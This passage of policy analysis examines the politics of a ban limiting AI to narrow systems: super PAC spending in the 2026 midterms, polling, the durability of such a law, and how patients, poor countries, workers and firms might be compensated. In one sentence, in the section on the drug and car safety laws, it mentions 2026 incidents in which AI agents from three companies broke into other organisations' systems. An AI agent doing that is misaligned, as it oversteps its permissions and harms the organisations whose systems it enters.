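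*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks of political funding from the AI industry. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. So the best-funded opponents of the industry's main network also depended on an AI company, and neither network was asking for a narrow-only policy.

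The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't much of a victory for either side.

After that, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the companies had realised how unpopular they were. The networks' advertisements also suggest this. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found some with slogans unrelated to AI. One praised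 a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The industry did badly when it did take a risk. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". By the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. However, about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also explains why super PACs' win rates are nearly worthless. Crypto's main super PAC boasted of winning about 92% of its races, but it had given money to many candidates who were certain to win. It won 10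 of its 18 competitive races.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, helped by anger about prices, corruption and a conflict with Iran. Any industry that had backed Republicans in close races would have lost its money. The results therefore show that AI money can't save a candidate in a landslide, but they are weak evidence of whether it could stop a particular bill in a quiet committee room, where lobbyists usually do their work.

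### What has passed so far

If concentrated interests usually win, existing rules should mostly be ones that AI companies can accept. This is roughly what happened at the national level in 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments would not stop any of the companies from building general AI.

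A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is a better test, since Anthropic has asked for regulation more loudly than any other company. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the text that Politico published in October. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer of a powerful system must prove that the system is safe. This difference matters a great deal when nobody knows how large the risk is, because whoever has to prove something will usually fail. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety groups objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, so publicity had some effect but did not change the bill's basic design.

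Local governments have been much bolder. In September, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

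These cases fit the theory fairly well, even though they first appear to contradict it. A school ban costs an AI company almost nothing, while parents and teachers already have organisations and meet every week. A data centre places a concentrated burden on the people who live beside it, while the company can build the next one elsewhere, a point Newton (2026) makes about data-centre bans in general in *The AI backlash needs a plan*. If enough places refuse, the cost to companies becomes serious. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity. Local opposition to data centres may therefore unintentionally achieve some of the limit on computing power that Aguirre wants.

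A national law would be harder to pass. Democrats plan many AI bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) notes that he keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Hashim's highest estimates the morning after the election were 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a narrow-only policy, which is very unlikely, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a law on the most advanced models in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, but it would probably be a version of ordinary safety rules.

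The companies have not behaved quite as the theory assumes. Anthropic's Amodei publicly called for slower development in September 2026, and other industry leaders said similar things. A company may sincerely want to slow down but refuse to do it alone because its rivals would take its customers. A law that bound all the firms equally could solve this version of Olson's problem, so some firms might oppose a narrow-only policy less fiercely than their financial interests would suggest, though none has yet supported such a policy.

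### Two laws that passed against an industry's wishes

Around 1960, American drug companies fought Senator Estes Kefauver's attempt to regulate their prices and make them prove that their products worked. By the summer of 1962 his bill had been greatly weakened. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs, and that one FDA official, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Within months Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill. Since then, companies have had to show in proper trials that a new drug is effective.

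Carmakers lost in a similar way four years later. The lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car design, and General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life. When this became known, the company's president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing. The 1966 car safety law also passed with no votes against it.

Both laws had a determined advocate and an event that made it embarrassing to take the industry's side. Supporters of a narrow-only policy already have several candidates for the advocate, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents from three companies broke into other organisations' systems, may be the beginnings of such an event. But neither law took away the industry's main product. Drug companies and carmakers kept selling drugs and cars, and passed the cost of the new rules on to customers. A ban on general AI would remove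 the product the companies have borrowed money to build, so they would have a reason to keep fighting long after a scandal had faded. A shock on the scale of thalidomide could be expected to produce strict testing and licensing, but a ban would probably require something worse, unless the law also offered some of its opponents something in return.

### What people want and what would serve them

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Public opinion therefore seems favourable to limits on AI, but support is highest for mild measures.

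| Poll, autumn 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies |
| Quinnipiac | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival |
| AP-NORC | 64% think AI is developing too fast |
| Tech.co's report of a voter study | Over half oppose companies building superintelligent AI |
| CBS News | Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it |

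The questions come from four sources: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026); and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They differ too much for an exact comparison, but support seems to shrink as the measure gets closer to a ban. A narrow-only policy also has to be compared with alternatives that include the safety standards almost everybody likes.

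People who agree that AI is moving too fast may still want different laws. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, which a narrow-only policy would allow. Newton blames this sort of disagreement for the failure to regulate social media, since Congress never settled what "safe" meant.

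Few voters care enough about AI to base their vote on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite an October poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In another poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. They offer gun control as a counter-example, since it has never been a top issue for most Americans but has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. In Olson's terms, a small share of very committed people can act on an issue when a large, mildly worried majority will not.

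Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that younger adults tended to be more excited about AI and older ones more worried. If people judged AI by their own chances of survival, the pattern should be the reverse, because at a 10% risk, the break-even age for a ten-year wait was about 57 for Americans, and people older than that would do better without the delay. Pew also found more worry among people with less education in many countries, which is its closest evidence on how opinion varies with income. The survey asked about feelings, not about a ban, and young Americans may have become gloomier since then because there are fewer first jobs for them in the occupations most exposed to AI. Still, nothing suggests that 70-year-olds are demanding faster AI in order to live longer. Most have probably never heard the argument, and many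 who have would not believe it.

The differences between countries are larger. About half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. People in poorer countries have more to gain from cheap expert advice, so their optimism at least partly matches their calculated interest. But South Korea is rich, so income can't be the whole explanation. Also, online surveys in countries like Indonesia mostly reach city-dwellers with good internet connections.

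American opinion divides much more clearly by party. In the AP-NORC poll, which Labow breaks down by party but not by age or income, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Differences in the life-years or wages each group stands to gain or lose would not explain a 22-point gap. Voters seem to take their views on AI partly from politicians they already trust, so these views could change quickly if those politicians changed theirs. Supporters of a limit can take some encouragement from the same poll, in which about eight in ten adults called it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the president's main argument for going fast.

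### Patients, and people who cannot organise

Wilson's scheme classes a policy's costs as either concentrated or widely spread, but a narrow-only policy has both kinds. The companies' losses are concentrated. The patients' losses are larger in human terms but spread across people who mostly do not know that they will fall ill, let alone that general AI would have cured them. If the companies had nothing at stake, the policy would be majoritarian, with many possible losers, many possible winners, and neither group organised.

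At present, companies can speak on patients' behalf. A firm that opposes a ban because of its share price will be more persuasive if it talks about children with cancer, and it can afford to fund patients' groups to make the same case. The argument may be sincere and even correct. But legislators would hear much more about the illnesses the companies choose than about those that matter most, and British or American patients would be far easier to bring to a hearing than Malawian ones.

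Patients can also organise without a company's backing. In October 1988, activists from ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to AIDS drugs. The agency was already changing its rules under such pressure, and in 1992 it created a system for approving some drugs on early evidence. The activists had one disease in common, often knew each other and could name the drugs they wanted. People who might be saved by a treatment that general AI has not yet discovered cannot name the treatment or find the others it would help. Patient groups would probably stay quiet about a narrow-only policy until the first such treatment appeared.

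Future generations, by contrast, cannot organize or vote, however much they have to gain, so others have to act for them. Philanthropists and campaign groups already do so, and because they are few and well funded, they can escape Olson's problem. This helps explain why concern about extinction has reached television advertisements. Hashim and colleagues mention one in Montana in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned that AI might cause extinction. But future generations did not choose these advocates and cannot dismiss them, which is an obvious weakness in a democracy, and opponents would be sure to mention it.

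### Keeping the law once it has passed

If the policy works, no one will be able to identify the people it saved, and voters may slowly decide that there was never any danger. After programmers fixed the year 2000 bug in old software in time, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that general AI is harmless and that it would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe each year. The law then bans it for ten years and no catastrophe occurs. She should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 50%, because the ban would produce ten quiet years in either case. If she forgets about the ban and reasons as if general AI had been in use, she will lower that estimate to 37%, and after twenty years to 26%. A good law would also prevent the kind of smaller incidents that persuaded people to support it. Supporters would have to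 remind people why the law exists by pointing to laboratory evidence or to accidents in countries without it.

Evidence against the policy would keep arriving. Each time a specialised system failed to find a cure, as with the ALS drug that never got past an early trial, somebody could say that general AI would have succeeded, and nobody could prove otherwise. A success abroad would be even harder for the policy to survive. If a general system in another country discovered a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, the policy's statistical victims would immediately become identifiable patients, whose doctors and families could demand a specific drug. A government could respond by importing the drug while keeping the ban. That would save the patients, but it would also make the ban look like a way of leaving other countries to take the risks and make the discoveries.

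Even modest pressure for repeal could end the law over several elections. Suppose each congressional election brings a 10% chance of repeal. Over ten years and five elections, the law has a 59% chance of surviving. With a 20% chance each time, that falls to 33%. For a 90% chance of lasting the decade, the risk at each election would have to be only about 2%. A single repeal might also be irreversible, because companies could train a general system soon afterward and a later Congress could not remove their knowledge of how to do it.

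The obstacles that make the law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal, since repeal too needs both houses and a president. An expiry date would remove that protection, because the law would end unless its supporters could assemble a majority again. But fairness to those who lose by the delay is a good reason to require another vote after ten years. A possible compromise is to require Congress to hold that vote but keep the law in force until it does.

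Opponents may be able to defeat the policy without repealing it. Congress banned TikTok after years of anger at social media companies, but, as Newton puts it, "no one bothered to enforce" the ban. A president who disliked a limit on AI could approve every application, underfund the inspectors or define "narrow" so loosely that a general agent qualified. Even a president who imposed a restriction might soon lift it, as happened to the order against Fable 5 after less than three weeks.

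Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to American reforms after they pass. He found that the reforms that last tend to change the interests of the groups they affect. When the government stopped setting air fares in 1978, airlines reorganised their routes and fleets around competition, and soon nobody powerful wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but the lobbies that had wanted the loopholes remained, and they got many of them restored.

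A narrow-only policy could last or be repealed, depending partly on what investors expected. If they moved their money into specialised tools for medicine, weather and engineering, a new industry would grow that had something to lose from general AI. But if they expected the ban to end, they would keep their data centres, researchers and lobbyists ready for that day. Waiting would be more profitable if the government seemed likely to give way.

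## Compensating those who lose

Compensation could make a narrow-only policy fairer to those who lose by it, and fewer of them might then work for its repeal. Congress has used compensation this way in trade policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* describes how Congress used to renew help for people hurt by imports when it cut tariffs. Compensation is harder under a narrow-only policy because some of the people who lose will die before anyone can pay them.

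### Winners who could pay but don't

Economists often judge a policy by whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. This is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. If the buyers gained £10 million and the landowners lost £6 million, the repeal would pass the test even without any payment to the landowners, because Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether to pay them.

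The economist Amartya Sen calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do pay, everybody is at least as well off as before and nobody needs the test. If they don't, knowing that somebody could have paid them is little comfort to the losers. Vilfredo Pareto had already argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if someone pays it, as Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document. Hicks did not think that losers should always receive money, but in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) he warned that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He also wanted economists to judge a reform together with the cost of compensating for it, and expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail.

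The test works especially badly when lives are at stake. Suppose a ban on general AI is worth $60,000 to its supporters for each patient who would lose a chance of a cure. If a patient would want $5 million to give up that chance, the ban fails the test because its supporters cannot offer enough. But if the ban already exists and the patient has only $50,000, lifting it also fails because he cannot offer its supporters enough. The test then favours whichever law is already in force. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found the opposite problem. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal may pass the test, because the winners could compensate the losers in each case. A narrow-only policy is a change of this kind, since it brings more safety and less medicine.

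### The people nobody can repay

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered compensation full only if it left a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. No payment can do that for a patient who dies waiting for a cure. Paying his widow may be kind, but it compensates only her. A government can offer patients something only while they are alive, and it has to offer it to all of them because nobody will ever know which ones general AI would have saved.

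Philosophers disagree about whether an offer of that kind is enough. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer, Jeb, who gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Like Jeb, ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. For about $5 million, we could pay either $500,000 to each person hurt or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Ex ante contractualists compare only people's prospects beforehand. On their view, Jeb has no reason to object to the 50 cents, and he should prefer a dollar in advance to the promise of $500,000 if he is hurt.

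Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already been paid his dollar. Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that people dislike risk and would live in fear of an uncompensated injury. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment would make up for that fear too. Defenders could also appeal to a general duty to help the injured. But if that duty requires paying Jeb $500,000, ex post contractualists, who compare how people end up, can also use it to permit flying. If it covers only the ambulance, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. Endörfer concludes that the ex post view better explains why we owe Jeb the large sum, and that guaranteeing such payments can make a risky practice acceptable.

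With AI, the large payment is impossible on both sides, because patients who have died cannot collect it and human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Any payment would have to be made in advance. If AI companies had to pay everyone on Earth for bearing a 1% risk of death, at the world-average value of $37,600 a person, they would owe about $308 trillion, or three years of the world's output. For a risk a thousand times smaller, they would owe $308 billion, which a rich industry might be able to pay over several years. So advance payment might justify a very small risk if people agreed to the price, but hardly a risk of 1%.

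Helping patients in advance is much cheaper, and they have a good claim to that help. Endörfer quotes a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. A ban with a large medical programme would be as safe as a ban alone and would give patients better prospects. Patients could therefore reasonably reject the ban alone, even if they could not reasonably reject the two together.

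### Medicine for patients

Anyone designing a compensation scheme has to decide who is eligible, how large their loss is against a baseline, whether to pay in money or in kind, where the funds come from, and how to make the promise credible. This section again uses ordinary safety rules as the baseline for all four groups.

Patients' eligibility for compensation has to depend on their disease. Specialists could list the diseases for which narrow systems seem least likely to substitute for general AI, and a public fund could concentrate on those. In the earlier example, each year of delay led to about 1.9 million deaths, because narrow systems failed to prevent half of the deaths that general AI could have prevented. If public money for specialised medical AI lowered that share to 40%, the toll for each year of delay would fall to about 1.5 million. Keep the Future Human proposes a national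 programme of AI-assisted science run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, though it does not present this as compensation.

Public money could also speed up trials. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial recruited Covid patients through about 175 ordinary hospitals and found within roughly 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. A trial of a drug for lung fibrosis could never go that fast, because it would have to follow each patient for much longer than RECOVERY's 28 days, but a permanent, publicly funded network of hospitals could find the patients sooner.

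Wider access to existing treatments might save as many lives as would be lost to the delay. Preventing 3% of the world's yearly deaths by any means would offset the 1.9 million. Most of the cheapest opportunities are in poor countries. But most of the people saved would not be those who lose by the delay. Saving a child in Malawi from malaria doesn't help an 80-year-old American with a failing heart, so a government that wanted to compensate her would have to spend money on her illness as well, even if the same money would save more years of life elsewhere.

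General taxation should fund the compensation, because a levy on medical AI would make the substitutes for general AI more expensive. A later government could break a promise to pay, and dying patients would struggle to enforce it, so a legislature could put several years' funding into a trust on the day the ban begins.

### Tools and money for poor countries

The best precedent for paying poor countries to give up a technology is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, pays for developing countries to comply. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Only part of that is due to the Fund, because rich countries phased them out without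 its money and industry found good substitutes.

The Fund pays a factory's "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that spares the ozone layer costs $1.3 million, the Fund pays $300,000. Some factories had already switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and now have to switch again. The rules in an Ozone Secretariat paper make them eligible for funding on the same terms as factories switching for the first time, so they don't lose money by having acted early.

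A similar fund for AI could pay the extra cost to a clinic of using specialised tools instead of a general assistant. At the Multilateral Fund's average grant, the 800 narrow tools in the earlier example would cost about $340 million to build, though individual costs would vary widely. Eligibility should depend on need rather than present use, or villages not yet online would receive nothing. Much of the help could be what the World Bank calls small AI, as long as the law permits the models inside it.

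The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weakest on substitutes and bargaining power. A factory that gives up one coolant can buy another, but a bundle of 800 narrow tools may never match the breadth of one good assistant. China and India had bargaining power because they could refuse to join the Protocol until rich countries offered money, which the rich countries did in 1990. Malawi builds no general AI, so it has nothing to withhold. If the United States and China agreed on a narrow-only policy, they could enforce it without paying Malawi anything, unless they wrote its share into the agreement.

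Even the Multilateral Fund gets less than its experts say it needs. A technical panel estimates the need every three years, and governments then decide how much to give. For 2027–2029 the panel put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57% of that, and $335 million of it was left over from earlier years. New contributions fell by nearly a third, from $525.6 million for 2024–2026, as set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, to $360 million. The leftover money suggests that countries have also been slow to spend what they had. Still, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all countries have met their first reduction targets.

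Two of the Fund's features would help an AI fund keep its promises. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and the treaty recognises that their ability to comply depends on receiving the money. An AI agreement could likewise release poor countries from its limits if donors stopped paying, but this would worry donors only if the released countries could build or host something dangerous.

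### Income and retraining for workers

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people who lost their jobs to imports. The programme paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for up to three years. According to United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), it has helped more than 5 million workers since 1974. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each.

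Eligibility was hard to prove because government investigators had to decide whether imports had caused the layoffs at each plant, and separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of petitions. Workers at a plant's suppliers and customers could qualify too, and an AI scheme would need the same rule to cover data-centre builders and software firms that depend on general assistants. People would also dispute the causes of layoffs under an AI scheme. If an AI company dismissed 5,000 people in the year a ban passed, its managers would blame the ban, while an investigator might blame an overvalued industry. Paying everyone who loses a job in certain industries would avoid these disputes, but would also pay some people whom the law did not hurt.

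The best evaluations of TAA are fairly encouraging. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, relied on differences in leniency among investigators, which made approval partly a matter of luck. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

Workers aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance instead of retraining. If someone had earned $50,000 and took a new job at $40,000, the government paid half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff, using records of 76,500 people. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Over four years it raised earnings by more than $18,000, compared with average earnings of $68,630 for those just below the cutoff. Recipients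 got about $5,600 each, and the government recovered more than it spent, through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

These workers benefited mostly by finding work sooner, rather than by finding better jobs. Wage insurance might not work as well for a 55-year-old machine-learning engineer if every AI company were dismissing engineers at once. The programme studied was also small, and in a much larger one, subsidised job-seekers could take jobs from each other. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects, so a scheme could reasonably let people choose between them.

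TAA failed mainly because it lacked credibility. Congress let it expire several times, and the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* says that officials stopped investigating new petitions in July 2022. Funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $29 million in 2024. A bill to revive the programme went to a House committee in March with 29 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans (LegiScan, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026). Meanwhile, the trade that the programme was meant to make acceptable has continued. But workers already approved, including 1,200 from a US Steel plant that closed in 2016, kept a lifetime right to training. An AI scheme should give each worker a legal right at the start, because such rights seem to last longer than programmes.

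### A budget for displaced workers

Suppose a narrow-only policy causes 100,000 Americans to lose their jobs each year. Of these, 60,000 soon find other work, but earn $70,000 a year instead of $90,000. Wage insurance pays them half the difference, $10,000 a year, for two years. The other 40,000 retrain at $27,000 each, which is TAA's average cost, not adjusted for inflation. Administration adds 10%. Once the programme has been running for a year, its annual budget looks like this.

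| Item | People | Cost each | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, workers in their first year | 60,000 | $10,000 | $600 million |
| Wage insurance, workers in their second year | 60,000 | $10,000 | $600 million |
| Retraining and extended benefits | 40,000 | $27,000 | $1,080 million |
| Administration | | | $228 million |
| Total | | | $2,508 million |

That is less than a hundredth of the 1% of national output that Jones found worth spending on AI safety in most of his simulations. The cost rises in proportion to the number of people, so a million lost jobs a year would cost $25 billion. The original estimate assumes that everybody applies. TAA used to approve more than 100,000 workers a year, but only 21,286 people took part in 2021, which suggests that most eligible workers never used it. If only a fifth applied, the original estimate would fall to about $500 million, and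 most of the people who lost out would get nothing.

The budget leaves out the savings that Hyman and colleagues found, because they may not last in a larger programme. It is also more generous than TAA, which paid no wage insurance to anyone whose new job paid over $50,000 and capped each worker's total at $10,000. Many AI workers would have received nothing under those rules. A legislature might be willing to exclude engineers who own valuable shares, but not the electricians who wired the data centres.

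### Whether firms and investors have a claim

Hicks described a harsh argument against compensation, that the losers should have allowed for the risk. He thought it was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as new inventions, but that applying it every time would weaken the case for other reforms. The argument has some force against compensating AI investors, because the heads of AI companies have warned for years that their products could be catastrophic. Someone who bought shares in 2026 could hardly be surprised by a law against those products. Courts have also let governments ban a product without compensating its producers. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol.

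Germany is closing its coal-fired power plants by 2038 and has agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion for closing the ones that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. RWE gets €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes how LEAG's payment works. The government first covers extra costs that the early closure directly causes, such as restoring mines and making up the incomes of employees who retire early or take worse-paid work. It calculates lost profits only when each plant closes, using a formula fixed in advance. The European Commission checked that Germany would not overpay LEAG. LEAG will receive the money in instalments, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*.

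The Commission's investigation took years and changed the terms. Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase out of coal* reports that Germany revised how it calculated RWE's lost profits while the investigation was under way. The original €2.6 billion may still have been too generous. RWE later agreed to stop burning coal in 2030, eight years early, without asking for more money, presumably because it expected little profit from coal in the 2030s.

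Germany held auctions to compensate owners of hard-coal plants for closing them. Each owner named the price at which it would close, and the lowest bids won. In the first auction, in 2020, the winners accepted an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, and the maximum allowed was €165,000. An auction could work for small AI developers and data-centre owners. It would not work well for the four or five frontier companies, because a government that had to stop all of them could not turn down the highest bid.

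Paying those companies for lost profits would be out of the question anyway. If a narrow-only policy halved Anthropic's value of about $2.2 trillion, full compensation for its shareholders alone would cost $1.1 trillion, or about $3,200 for every American. That is more than 200 times what Germany promised its two coal companies. Much of the expected profit also depends on endangering other people.

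Some of the German features would still be useful. A government could pay for costs that the law directly causes, such as ending contracts and converting data centres to narrow systems, and pass part of the money straight to employees. It could also give companies several years' notice instead of cash. Small firms that built products on general assistants have a better claim to compensation than the frontier companies, since they relied on a legal product and did not create the risk. TAA's branch for firms paid 50 to 75% of the cost of improving a business, up to $75,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A similar grant could help a small company move to narrow tools.

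A power plant is also easy to monitor, but a company could close a general AI project, collect the money and keep a copy of the model. Payment would have to wait until inspectors had verified what the company did with its models and chips, and even then they could not be sure they had found every copy.

### How the schemes fail

Firms may also expand to be paid for stopping. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, and some factories made more of the gas to destroy it. The Multilateral Fund guarded against this by refusing to pay for converting equipment installed after 25 July 1995. An AI scheme would need a similar cutoff date, preferably one before anybody proposed the payments.

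| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The government stops paying | Funding falls while the ban stays, as trade continued after TAA closed | Individual legal rights, and money in a trust from the start |
| Donors pay too little | Pledges fall below an independent estimate of need, as in Kigali in 2026 | A formula that fixes each donor's share in advance |
| Firms receive too much | A company's shares jump when the government announces the terms, or it closes earlier than agreed for no extra money | Payment at closure, a cap and an outside check |
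| Firms build in order to be bought out | Orders for chips and large training runs surge while legislators debate | No payment for anything built after an early cut-off date |
| Losers never collect | Few eligible people apply | Automatic enrolment and simple rules |

Small eligibility rules can keep compensation from reaching workers. A Canadian trial of wage insurance required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. The first American version had the same deadline, and few workers received anything until Congress dropped the deadline in 2009.

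A legislature might try to prevent the first failure by suspending the ban whenever compensation stopped. That would give the ban's supporters a strong reason to keep paying, but it would also let opponents end the ban by blocking a budget, which is much easier than repealing a law. Paying into the trust before the ban begins avoids this problem, although it requires taxpayers to spend the money before anyone has lost anything.
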